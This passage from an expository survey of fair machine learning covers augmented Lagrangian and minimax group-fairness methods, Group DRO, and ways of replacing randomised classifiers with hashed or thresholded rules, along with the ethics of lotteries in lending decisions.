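Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, apply the idea to inequality constraints. They prove a zero gap for continuous losses if the set of nearly feasible models with low loss is closed and bounded. To guarantee that the optimal multiplier and α are finite, they also assume smooth functions and conditions on the curvature at the optimum. The models then approach feasibility and optimality during training, without averaging, if each one nearly minimises the augmented Lagrangian. Nearly minimising it is still hard for a neural network. Rahimi and colleagues add that the extra parameter is difficult to tune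 and can make training numerically unstable.

In tests on COMPAS, the last network trained with the augmented Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than the last one trained with the ordinary Lagrangian. The share of predictions that changed when gender was reversed fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. A random mixture of networks trained with the ordinary Lagrangian did about as well as the last network trained with the augmented Lagrangian.

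This casts some doubt on the result of Elenter and colleagues, who found little difference between the last network and the mixture on the same dataset and with the same type of constraint. The size of the difference evidently depends on details of training that the theory does not cover.

### How far one model can fall short

Rahimi and colleagues define the closure–realization gap to measure the difference between what a mixture of models can achieve and what one model can achieve. At a kink in the dual function, the possible slopes are averages of the constraint values of different Lagrangian minimisers. For each average, they find the distance to the constraint values of the closest single minimiser. The gap is the largest of these distances.

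In the one-weight example, the slopes at λ = 0 range from −0.1 to 0.1, but the only minimisers have disparities of −0.1 and 0.1. Fairness requires an average of zero, which is 0.1 from both, so the closure–realization gap is 0.1.

The gap is zero if the dual function has no kink at the optimum, since every minimiser then satisfies the constraints. It is also zero in a decomposable class without atoms, where one function can equal one minimiser for some people and another for the rest. A positive gap arises only because smooth functions cannot switch between minimisers so abruptly.

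The theory applies to kernel methods, which build a function from similarities between data points, and not to neural networks. Rahimi and colleagues choose a kernel class that can approximate every function in a decomposable class, and let the permitted complexity grow with the amount of data. The error in the estimated optimal value then shrinks to zero, whereas Chamon and Ribeiro's bound still includes the term (1 + Λ)Kν however much data there is. Under a further condition on the problem, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times the data.

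More data does not always make the model itself feasible. Rahimi and colleagues construct a problem with one feature between 0 and 1 in which the closure–realization gap is exactly 1/4. Two types of minimiser tie, and a learner that returns the wrong type violates the constraint by 1/4 even in the limit of infinite data. They note that increasing the complexity faster could let the model approximate an abrupt switch and reduce the violation, but they do not determine how fast it must grow.

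Their guarantee for a single model also assumes that minimisers on the training data approach those for the whole population. They have a general test for this assumption only when the best output for each person is unique, in which case the gap is zero anyway. They had to check the example with a gap of 1/4 by hand.

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to constraints that must hold for every person instead of on average. For non-convex models, they prove that some Lagrangian minimiser is nearly optimal and nearly feasible, but not that every minimiser is.

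### A mixture or one large network?

Mixtures are attractive because their guarantee covers the true rates and does not depend on how rich the models are. For neural networks, however, the guarantee requires solving a difficult training problem almost perfectly. The linear program of Cotter and colleagues is more dependable in practice. It uses the measured rates of the saved models and works whether or not training has converged, but it produces a poor mixture if those models are poor.

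The case for a single network rests on theorems about smooth losses, and the supporting experiments are small. Chamon and Ribeiro, and later Elenter and colleagues, used networks with one or two layers and tested whether predictions changed with a person's recorded gender or race. Barthakur and Chamon achieved low disparities in acceptance rates without a mixture, but only on one small dataset. Neither the theorems nor the experiments show that a large network trained in this way will satisfy equal opportunity or equalised odds.

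A developer can decide whether to randomise in a particular application by measuring the true rates of the saved networks on data not used for training. The linear program then gives the lowest loss that any mixture of these networks can achieve within the limits. If a single network meets the limits with almost the same loss, there is little reason to randomise. If none does, a larger network may help when the saved ones were too simple, but the developer cannot rely on this when the optimal multipliers leave many people's decisions tied.

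## The smallest risk for the worst-off group

Equality constraints can make one group worse off without helping any other. A different aim avoids this by dropping equality. Let R_a(f) be the risk in group a, the share of its members for whom the decision is wrong. The lender now looks for the rule that makes the largest group risk as small as possible:

min over f of [ max over a of R_a(f) ].

This aim is called minimax group fairness. It involves no fairness constraint, but it still leads to a game with multipliers.

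### A game over group weights

Write t for the largest group risk. The lender minimises t subject to R_a(f) ≤ t for every group. With a non-negative multiplier q_a for each group, the Lagrangian is

t + Σ_a q_a(R_a(f) − t) = t(1 − Σ_a q_a) + Σ_a q_a R_a(f).

If the multipliers do not sum to 1, the lender can make the Lagrangian as low as it likes by choosing an extreme t. The second player must therefore choose multipliers that sum to 1. These act as weights on the groups, and the Lagrangian becomes the weighted average Σ_a q_a R_a(f).

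At fixed weights, the lender minimises the overall risk, with no fairness requirement, in an imaginary population where group a's share is q_a instead of p_a. The second player chooses the least favourable weights, which make this minimum as high as possible. The weights form a compact convex set and the group risks are linear in f, so Sion's theorem gives a zero duality gap for randomised rules. At the solution, a group has positive weight only if its risk equals the largest group risk.

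Take the earlier lender with evenly spread scores, but suppose it cannot see the group. It sees one feature x, spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in both groups. The chance of repayment is x in group 1 and x − 0.2 in group 0. With a cutoff of s on x, the group risks are

R_1 = 0.2875 + 1.25(s − 0.5)² and R_0 = 0.2875 + 1.25(s − 0.7)².

If group 1 has weight q, the best cutoff is 0.7 − 0.2q and the lowest weighted risk is 0.2875 + 0.05q(1 − q). This risk is highest at q = 1/2, where the cutoff is 0.6 and both groups have a risk of 30%.

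Suppose group 1 makes up 90% of the population. A lender who minimises overall risk uses a cutoff of 0.52, which gives risks of 28.8% in group 1 and 32.8% in group 0. Moving to the minimax cutoff lowers group 0's risk from 32.8% to 30% and raises the overall risk from 29.2% to 30%. Giving group 0 more than half the weight would make group 1 the worse-off group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) likewise notes that, for prediction in general, shifting weight between two groups reduces the disparity only until their risks are equal, and can increase it after that.

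The mathematics comes from Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decisions, in which a statistician must choose a decision rule without knowing which of several probability distributions produced the data. *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (Wald, 1945) studies minimax rules, which have the smallest possible maximum risk over these distributions. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) uses theorems about zero-sum games to show that minimax rules exist under weak conditions, even when the loss takes only the values 0 and 1. According to a biography published by the University of St Andrews, Wald's first paper on the subject already contained the least favourable prior distribution. In the lender's problem, each group is one of the possible distributions and the weights are the prior.

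However, Wald's statistician faces only one of the distributions, while the lender's rule applies to every group at once. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax statistical procedure* also warns that the minimax principle does not always lead to a reasonable choice. The principle can select a rule for its slightly lower maximum risk even if its risk is much higher everywhere else.

### When the groups compete

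If the lender knows the group and may use any rule, its decisions about one group don't affect the risk in another. Each group gets its own best rule, with a cutoff of 1/2, and the minimax aim doesn't change these rules. In the earlier example with two ROC curves, no rule can lower group 0's risk, so the unconstrained rule is already minimax. Equalised odds, by contrast, raised group 1's risk by 11 percentage points.

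A blind lender also faces no trade-off if, once the features are known, knowing the group does not help predict repayment, as in the three districts. Accepting only applicants from the North gives each group its lowest possible risk, 24.3% in group 1 and 32.3% in group 0. Demographic parity raised these risks to 29.7% and 53.7%.

*When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) proves similar results for trained models. The proofs require that the features reveal the group and that the model family includes every model formed by using one of its members for one group and another for the rest. If ordinary training left some group with more risk than necessary, replacing the model for that group alone would lower the overall risk, so training would not have minimised it.

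They compared ordinary training with a minimax algorithm on 36 combinations of dataset and grouping, using five types of model, all of which took the group as an input. For every type of model, their tests on held-out data ruled out that ordinary training reduced worst-group accuracy by as much as one percentage point on average, compared with the minimax algorithm. This is partly because the minimax algorithm optimised some models poorly, particularly neural networks.

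Lowering one group's risk can raise another's when the rule cannot tell the groups apart or the model family is too limited to treat them separately. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an extreme case of a limited family. Suppose there are ten groups, everyone would repay, and the lender has ten models, each of which refuses everyone in a different group and approves everyone else. Any single model has a worst-group risk of 100%, but choosing one of the ten uniformly at random gives every group a risk of 10%.

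### Two groups with opposite labels

The conflict is greatest when two groups look identical to the lender but everyone in group 1 would repay and everyone in group 0 would default. Any blind rule accepts the same fraction u of both groups, so the risk is 1 − u in group 1 and u in group 0. The two risks add to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2.

If all applicants have identical features, a deterministic rule must either accept everybody or refuse everybody, and both choices give a worst-group risk of 1. Flipping a fair coin for each applicant lowers this to 1/2, the lowest any rule can achieve. In the dual, if group 1 has weight q and group 2 has weight 1 − q, the lowest weighted risk is the smaller of q and 1 − q. Its maximum is 1/2, reached when the weights are equal, and accepting and refusing then give the same weighted risk. The duality gap for deterministic rules is therefore 1 − 1/2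 = 1/2.

The gap disappears if applicants also differ in some irrelevant continuous feature with the same distribution in both groups. The lender can then accept everyone above the median of that feature, which is half of each group, and the worst-group risk is again 1/2. The theorem of Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz guarantees that a fixed rule can replace a randomised one in this way for any finite number of groups whose distributions have no atoms. Finding that rule may be hard, because the same split must suit every group. Larsen and colleagues use overlapping pairs of groups with opposite labels to prove that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can always find a near-optimal fixed rule, even when ordinary training is easy.

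This example also shows how much the minimax aim can raise the overall error rate. If group 1 is 90% of the population, accepting everybody is wrong for 10% of people, while the coin flip is wrong for 50%.

### Is a fixed split as fair as a coin flip?

The two rules have the same group risks but treat individuals differently. A coin flip gives every applicant a 50% chance of a wrong decision, while a fixed split makes the right decision certain for half of each group and the wrong one certain for the other half, depending on a trait unrelated to repayment.

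One defence of the split is that nobody chose their value of the irrelevant feature, so the split works like a lottery held before they applied. This is a good defence of a single decision, but a weaker one when decisions recur. If every lender splits on the same feature, they all refuse the same people, whereas separate coin flips would spread the refusals across more people. The designer of a split also decides who loses, and might pick a feature that is correlated with some other disadvantage.

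These objections concern predictability and repetition more than determinism. A split on the last digits of a randomly assigned application number is a fixed function of the data, but it would avoid them. If the lender instead flips a coin once and then accepts or refuses everybody, the result is no better than a bad split, because one group ends up with all the mistakes even though each group's expected risk is still 1/2. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) avoids this by defining a randomised predictor as one that makes a fresh draw for every query.

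### Two algorithms and what they return

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, look for a minimax rule that is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other rule lowers one group's risk without raising another's. Pareto efficiency matters here because several rules may share the same worst-group risk. Their algorithm, APStar, trains a model with a set of group weights and finds the groups whose risk is at least as high as the lowest maximum so far. It then moves weight towards those groups and trains again, taking smaller steps until the maximum improves.

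APStar returns a single model. It doesn't need a mixture because the model outputs probabilities and the training loss is convex in them, so averaging two models' outputs does at least as well as choosing between the models at random. But converting the probabilities into decisions can reintroduce the gap. In the example with opposite labels, the best output is 1/2 for everyone, and any fixed rule that breaks the tie using only the output gives one group a risk of 1.

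The largest gains were on MIMIC-III, a dataset of clinical notes on intensive-care patients. Martinez and colleagues predicted which patients would die, and formed eight groups from age, ethnicity and the outcome itself.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Sampling all groups equally | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
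| APStar | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| APStar, then adjusted to equalise accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The last step narrows the gap but lowers average accuracy and does nothing for the worst-off group.

On the Adult data, where sex defined the groups, APStar raised men's accuracy only from 80.5% to 81.3%, and part of that came from using a neural network instead of logistic regression. On German credit data, the differences in accuracy were smaller than the variation between test splits. Singh and colleagues point out that the clear gains occurred only when the label helped define the groups. The label isn't available when a rule makes its prediction, so the rule has to trade accuracy in one of those groups against accuracy in another. Their accuracies are true positive and true negative rates, which makes this problem a worst-case counterpart of equalised odds.

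Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, solve the game by repeated play, much as Agarwal and colleagues do for equality constraints. Each round trains a model at the current weights, then multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηR_a), where η is the step size. The output mixes all the trained models with equal probability. With K groups, (ln K)/(2ν²) rounds bring the worst-group risk within ν of the minimum, provided each round finds the best model for its weights. For four groups and ν = 0.01, that is about 6,900 rounds.

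A second version minimises overall risk while keeping every group's risk below a chosen limit, and can cap false positive rates instead. Only minimising the highest group false positive rate would be useless, because rejecting everyone reduces it to zero. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in the worst-off group. Capping this rate at 5% gave an overall error of 39%, compared with 44% at a cap of zero.

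### Comparison with equal risks

Diana and colleagues used six datasets with between 395 and 50,790 records, and on two of them they compared their algorithm with one that equalises error rates. On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex, the minimax mixture had group errors between 29.5% and 32.5%, while equalising them gave every group an error of 38% to 39%. These are results on the training data, and neither algorithm was guaranteed to find the best model in each round, so poor optimisation may explain part of the difference. On data about bicycle hire in Seoul, grouped by season, they used linear regression, which could be trained exactly. Equalising the errors raised them in winter and autumn and lowered them in no season.

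A rule that gives every group the same risk gives no group a lower risk than the minimax rule does. If the shared risk is r, then r is at least the minimax value, and no group's risk under the minimax rule exceeds that value. The argument requires both rules to come from the same family, and it does not cover demographic parity or equalised odds, because these criteria may leave the risks unequal.

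The signs of the multipliers explain the difference. Under an equality constraint, the total weight on a better-off group's risk can be negative, so that mistakes on that group lower the Lagrangian, whereas minimax weights are never negative. Diana and colleagues note that nonnegative weights also keep problems such as linear regression convex.

A minimax rule can still leave large gaps between groups when closing them would not help the worst-off group, such as the 11-point gap between the groups with different ROC curves. The minimax criterion also does not depend on which types of mistake make up a group's risk. If a lender wrongly refuses applicants in one group and wrongly accepts applicants in another, the two groups may have equal risks, although the applicants would not see those mistakes as equivalent.

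### Groups with noisy labels

A group's risk may be high because the rule fits it badly or because its labels are hard to predict. The minimax objective does not distinguish between these cases. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the problem with two groups and squared error. Every outcome in the first group is 0.1, while outcomes in the second are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

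| Prediction | Risk in first group | Risk in noisy group | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The minimax choice is 0.6, which lowers the noisy group's risk by 0.03 and raises the other group's by 0.21. Most of the noisy group's risk is unavoidable, since even a perfect estimate of its mean would leave a risk of 0.25. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the largest regret instead, which selects 0.3. A group's regret is its risk minus the lowest risk any available model could give it.

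Regret can also mislead. In another of their examples, one model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in the two groups, and a second has risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4. A third has risks of 0 and 1, so regret in the first group is measured against a risk of 0. Minimax regret then prefers the first model by a small margin, although the second is far better for the second group and almost as good for the first.

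The lender must also estimate each group's lowest risk. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) shows that an error common to all the estimates is harmless because it shifts every regret equally, so only the spread of the errors matters. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) instead measures each group's improvement over a baseline as a fraction of the most it could have gained. Regret seems the better default for a lender when labels are much noisier in one group, provided there is enough data to estimate that group's lowest risk.

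### Worst-group training of large networks

Deep learning researchers call the same objective group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition across languages, describes the standard algorithm. For each batch of data, the algorithm updates the group weights as Diana and colleagues do, then takes one gradient step on the weighted loss. It keeps a single network instead of returning a mixture, so the guarantee for mixtures does not apply.

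Recent work applies the method to language models, with types of task or text as the groups. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained in the ordinary way on a set of mathematics problems solved 33.9% of the worst group's problems at the first attempt. A basic form of Group DRO raised this to 37.7%, and a version that corrects for noisy loss estimates raised it to 39.6%. The basic form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the corrected version spread it across about 24.

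*STaR-DRO* (2026) limits how far the weights can rise and increases them only for groups with excess loss. On the open-weight language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, its average group loss was 34.4% below that of standard Group DRO. Both results fit the concern about noise, since the gains came from making the weights less sensitive to high losses. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and that one earlier remedy discards a fraction of the examples with the highest losses.

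*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that large networks can memorise the few training examples from a minority group and reach almost perfect accuracy on them while still relying on misleading features. The training loss on these examples is then close to zero, so the algorithm does not raise the group's weight, even if the network does badly on new members. The method also needs a group label for every training and validation example.

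## Replacing a randomised rule with a fixed one

If the optimal rule has to randomise but the institution wants each person to get the same answer every time, it needs a deterministic rule with almost the same acceptance and error rates. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) studied how closely such a rule can match the original in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*. No fixed rule can match a random decision about a single person, so they compare only rates over many people, such as a group's true positive rate, which determine the risk and the fairness measures.

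### Atoms and thresholding

Suppose a fraction P of a group has identical features x, and the randomised rule accepts them with probability f(x). A deterministic rule must accept all of them or none. Cotter and colleagues prove that, for some rate and some pattern of labels, every deterministic rule is then off by at least

P × min(f(x), 1 − f(x)).

To see why, suppose these are the only people in the group who would repay. The share of the group that is accepted and would repay is P × f(x) under the lottery, but 0 or P under a fixed rule, and decisions about other people can't make up the difference. If 10% of a group have identical features and the lottery accepts half of them, the error is at least five percentage points. For other rates, such as the acceptance rate, decisions about other people may compensate.

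The usual way to remove randomness is thresholding, which accepts a person if their acceptance probability f(x) is above 1/2. This changes a rate by at most the average of min(f, 1 − f) over the people the rate covers, so it works well for a rule that rarely randomises. But the error doesn't necessarily shrink as the atoms get smaller. If every applicant has a 51% chance of acceptance, thresholding raises the acceptance rate from 51% to 100%, even if no two applicants are alike.

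Thresholding can also break the fairness constraint. In the earlier family of three models, the best fair mixture used h₁ with probability 1/3 and h₂ with probability 2/3. Thresholding uses h₂'s prediction whenever the two disagree, so the result is h₂, which has a disparity of −0.1. In the equalised odds example with two ROC curves, thresholding denies loans to everyone in group 1 who had a 37% chance of getting one. That group's false positive rate falls from 50% to 20.6% and its true positive rate from 75% to 60.3%, while group 0's rates stay at 50% and 75%.

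### A repeatable random number

Hashing replaces the coin flip with a number computed from the person's features. The rule has four steps.

1. Assign the person to a cluster. With the finest clustering, two people share a cluster only if their features are identical.
2. Apply a hash function h, which turns the cluster into a whole number from 1 to k.
3. Convert this into u = (2h − 1)/(2k), which lies between 0 and 1.
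4. Accept the person if f(x) ≥ u.

The lender picks h at random once and then keeps it, so the same features always give the same number. A person with f(x) = 0.37 is accepted if their number is at most 0.37, which is true of about 37% of clusters. This is a practical version of splitting small cells by the last digits of people's income.

The lender must pick h from a pairwise independent family, in which all k² pairs of numbers are equally likely for any two clusters. Under this condition, Cotter and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each of m chosen rates changes by less than

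1/(2k) + √((m/δ) Σ_c P(c)² E[1/(2k) + f(1 − f) | c]),

where P(c) is cluster c's share of the people the rate covers. The lender can make k so large that the terms containing it hardly matter. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 people, all with different features and a 50% chance of acceptance. With 95% probability, both acceptance rates are then within 3.2 percentage points of 50%. This is a cautious bound, since the standard deviation of each rate is only half a point. The error shrinks as clusters get smaller or as f gets closer to 0 or 1, just as in the lower bound.

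For a mixture of several models, Cotter and colleagues also propose variable binning, which sorts the people in each cluster along some scale and divides them into bins sized in proportion to the models' probabilities. With h₁ and h₂, about a third of each cluster would use h₁ and the rest h₂. This needs fewer bins than hashing, so the same model more often classifies neighbours.

### Tests on six datasets

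Cotter and colleagues trained mixtures of three to five linear models, using the two-player method described earlier for neural networks. They aimed to maximise the sum of the true positive rates at false positive rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. At each of these false positive rates, the protected group's true positive rate had to be within one percentage point of the overall rate.

The table shows how much each replacement differed from the mixture on test data. The first number is the change in the sum of the true positive rates, and the second is the largest change in the gap between the protected group and the whole population.

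| Dataset | Thresholding | Hashing | Variable binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 0.012, 0.03 | 0.004, 0.01 | 0.000, 0.02 |
| COMPAS | 0.002, 0.00 | 0.005, 0.03 | 0.002, 0.02 |
| Law school | 0.099, 0.11 | 0.001, 0.03 | 0.000, 0.02 |
| Adult | 0.005, 0.03 | 0.002, 0.01 | 0.002, 0.01 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.024, 0.03 | 0.004, 0.01 | 0.013, 0.01 |
| Business listings | 0.014, 0.01 | 0.001, 0.02 | 0.001, 0.01 |

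Thresholding did worst on the law school data, where it changed the gap by 11 percentage points, but it did best on COMPAS. Hashing changed the gap by at most one point on the training data and by up to three on the test data. Three points is more than the tolerance the mixtures were trained to meet, so a lender should measure the gap again after hashing.

In a second experiment, the models predicted a number, and their predictions had to have nearly the same distribution in the protected group as in the whole population. Averaging the models' predictions, the counterpart of thresholding here, failed on four of the six datasets. Hashing and variable binning both kept the squared error close to the mixture's. But variable binning changed the gap between the two distributions by up to 18 points in one of ten ranges, while hashing changed it by at most seven.

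### Similar people, different answers

A fixed rule may not stop people from retrying until they get the result they want. A spam filter that uses a hash of the message in place of a random number treats identical copies alike, but Cotter and colleagues point out that a spammer can get a new hash each time by changing the spaces in the message.

The same weakness makes hashing unfair to individuals, because a trivial difference can decide someone's outcome. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, measure this with a distance d between people, which runs from 0 to 1. A randomised rule is metric-fair if similar people have similar chances, or

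|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ αd(x,x′) + β

for some constants α and β. For a fixed rule drawn from a family, the left-hand side becomes the probability that the two people get different answers.

Plain hashing gives two people unrelated numbers, however similar they are. If their acceptance probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51, they get different decisions with probability 0.50 × 0.49 + 0.50 × 0.51 = 0.50. Wu and colleagues prove that in the worst case plain hashing is almost as unfair as deciding every case arbitrarily.

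Using one random number for everybody makes similar people likely to get the same decision. Two people with acceptance probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 get different decisions only if the number falls between those values, which happens 1% of the time. But if everyone has a 50% chance of acceptance, this rule accepts everybody or nobody, so the acceptance rate is correct only on average over possible draws.

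Wu and colleagues combine the two ideas. They first use a locality-sensitive hash, which puts two people in different buckets with a probability equal to their distance d. A pairwise independent hash then gives each bucket its own number. Suppose f(x) ≤ f(x′), and write f and f′ for the two probabilities. People in the same bucket get different answers only if its number falls between f and f′, while people in different buckets have independent numbers. Apart from a rounding error of at most 2/k, the probability of different answers is

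(1 − d)(f′ − f) + d[f(1 − f′) + f′(1 − f)] = f′ − f + 2f(1 − f′)d.

The last term is at most d/2, so the new rule is metric-fair with α + 1/2 and β + 2/k in place of α and β. If the two people are 0.05 apart, they get different answers about 3.5% of the time.

This probability is an average over the possible hash functions, but the lender uses only one. Wu and colleagues therefore also bound the share of similar pairs that a single rule separates. In their example, with α = 1, β = 0 and k = 500, there is at least a 75% probability that the rule separates at most 24% of the pairs within a distance of 0.05. This is a weak guarantee, although the expected share of separated pairs is at most 7.9%.

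However, larger buckets make the overall rates less predictable. This could be a serious problem for group fairness if the members of a group resemble one another, because a few buckets would then determine most of the group's acceptance rate. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for protected groups to future work and report no experiments. The lender also has to choose a distance that captures the relevant similarities, and not every distance has a suitable hash.

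### Half of 1,000 tied applicants

Suppose 1,000 people in one group have the same score, exactly at the cutoff, and the optimal rule accepts half of them. The rule can require a lottery like this in only a few cells, but those cells may contain many people. The lender could flip a coin for each application, hash a case number, or accept the people whose birthdays fall before the median date.

| | Fresh coin flip | Hash of a case number | Birthday |
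|---|---|---|---|
| Number accepted | 500 ± 16 | 500 ± 16 | 500 |
| Same answer the second time | half the time | always, if the number is permanent | always |
| Chance of success within five applications | 97% | 50%, or 97% if each application gets a new number | 50% |
| Chance that two otherwise identical people get different answers | 50% | 50% | 0% or 100%, depending on their birthdays |

The ± figures are standard deviations. If the lender decides all the cases together, it can accept exactly 500 by drawing names or taking the 500 lowest hashed numbers.

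Hashing stops people from gaining by reapplying only if the hashed number is permanent. If it is a case number that changes with every application, people can reapply until they are accepted, as they could with the coin. Hashing a person's features is also risky, because an applicant could get a new hash by reporting an income one pound higher. And if all 1,000 people have identical features, hashing the features would accept everybody or nobody, as the lower bound implies. Hashing a permanent identity number avoids these problems, as long as the hash function is secret and nobody can choose their number to suit it.

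The birthday rule is the easiest to explain and needs no secrecy, but like any split on a shared feature, it can lead every lender to refuse the same people.

Locality-sensitive hashing would treat similar applicants more consistently. If it divides the 1,000 applicants into 20 buckets of 50, two applicants at a distance of 0.05 get different answers only 2.5% of the time, but the standard deviation of the number accepted rises from 16 to 112.

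### Equal claims and equal chances

Those who defend lotteries see the randomness as valuable in itself. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. A person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it, perhaps because they need or deserve it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it directly to one of them ignores the other's claim. A lottery gives both patients a chance of getting the kidney, which is the next best thing to getting it.

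Broome extends the argument to unequal claims. If equal claims call for equal chances, it would be strange to give someone with a slightly weaker claim no chance. Jain and colleagues therefore consider a weighted lottery that fills one place at a time, giving each remaining person a chance proportional to their claim. If two people with claims of 0.6 and 0.5 want one loan, their chances are about 55% and 45%.

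They also argue that fixed rules hide how uncertain predictions are. In one version of the Adult data, 95% of people have features that appear with both high and low incomes. Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, so always following one model's ranking makes some people bear its mistakes every time.

The harm grows when many institutions use similar models. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools. If that supplier's model underrates a candidate, every company that uses it may refuse them. Early refusals can also weaken later applications, for example when poor access to treatment lowers a patient's predicted life expectancy.

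The argument from claims is strongest for tied scores, where the lender has no reason to prefer one applicant to another. It is weaker for the other lotteries in the theory of optimal rules. A lottery at the cutoff gives no chance to someone just below it, and the equalised odds lottery gives the same chance to people with very different scores, so neither fits Broome's theory. A weighted lottery would fit the theory but be less accurate. If the two claims above are chances of repayment, it lowers the chance that the loan is repaid from 60% to about 55%.

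### Cutoffs that people can work towards

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) gives a different reason for randomising. In strategic classification, people can change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision. With a fixed cutoff, everyone within a certain distance below it changes their features enough to reach it and is accepted. Someone slightly further away doesn't, because the cost is too high, and is refused. Both the decision and the cost incurred jump at that distance, so no constant M can keep the difference between two people's outcomes below M times the distance between them.

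One remedy is to draw the cutoff at random from a distribution that is not too concentrated anywhere. If the cutoff is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a difference of 0.01 in score changes a person's chance of scoring above it by at most five percentage points. A linear program then finds the most accurate distribution that meets the chosen limit.

On 5,000 simulated people with realistic credit scores, randomising reduced the largest difference in acceptance probability per unit of distance from 4.4 to 0.1. The F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On records of 18,692 law students, the F1 score fell more, from 0.68 to 0.59, when randomising reduced the largest difference from 3.2 to 0.56.

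Any fixed cutoff separates people just above it from people just below it, so the jump occurs even without strategic behaviour. Wu and colleagues prove a related result for every finite family of fixed rules, including hashed ones. Unless every rule accepts everybody or nobody, some arbitrarily similar pair of people will get different answers with probability at least 1/n, where n is the number of rules.

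The objection to fixed cutoffs, that they can treat similar people differently, also applies to a hashed rule once the lender has chosen the hash function. Before that choice, similar people can still have similar chances of approval. A fresh lottery is no better at preventing different outcomes, because two people who each have a 50% chance of approval get different decisions half the time.

### Which objections apply to a hashed rule?

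Hashing prevents the same person from getting different decisions on different days. Singh and Khim suggest derandomising partly for this reason. They also object that people with identical features can get different decisions. A hash of the features avoids this second problem but cannot split an atom. Splitting one requires giving different decisions to people with identical features, as a hash of an identity number does.

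A hashed rule is easier to debug than a lottery because an auditor can repeat any decision exactly. But the explanation for the applicant is hardly better, since "your number was above 0.5" gives no more reason for a refusal than "you lost the coin toss". Odds that depend on group membership also raise the same legal problem as group-dependent cutoffs.

The charge of arbitrariness applies fully to hashing. Jain and colleagues describe research on models that are equally accurate but disagree about individuals. Some of those researchers consider it unfair just to pick one such model, and recommend reducing the disagreement or declining to predict in the affected cases. Choosing a hash function means making such a pick. Tang and Zhang trace the concern about randomness in high-stakes decisions partly to equalised odds itself, which limits group rates and ignores the consequences for individuals,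 and hashing does not solve that problem.

Hashing can preserve equal chances if the lender draws the function at random and nobody can choose their identity number. If each lender draws its own function, hashing can also reduce the number of people refused by every lender. With five lenders, about 31 of the 1,000 tied applicants would be refused by all of them, compared with 500 if the lenders shared one function or all used birthdays.

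Hashing can protect against gaming only while the hash function is secret. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show that when people adapt to a rule, the most accurate randomised rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one. It can be more accurate if two equally good fixed rules call for different changes and nobody can satisfy both. But their model draws a new classifier for every decision. A hashed rule has the same effect only while applicants cannot work out which function the lender chose, and every decision they see helps them work it out.

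Changing the hash function from time to time would limit what applicants can learn and give tied applicants who were refused another chance. If the lender draws a new function once a year, a tied applicant gets one new chance a year, however often they apply. The lender has to decide how long a refusal should last, because longer refusals make decisions more consistent but keep unlucky applicants out for longer.
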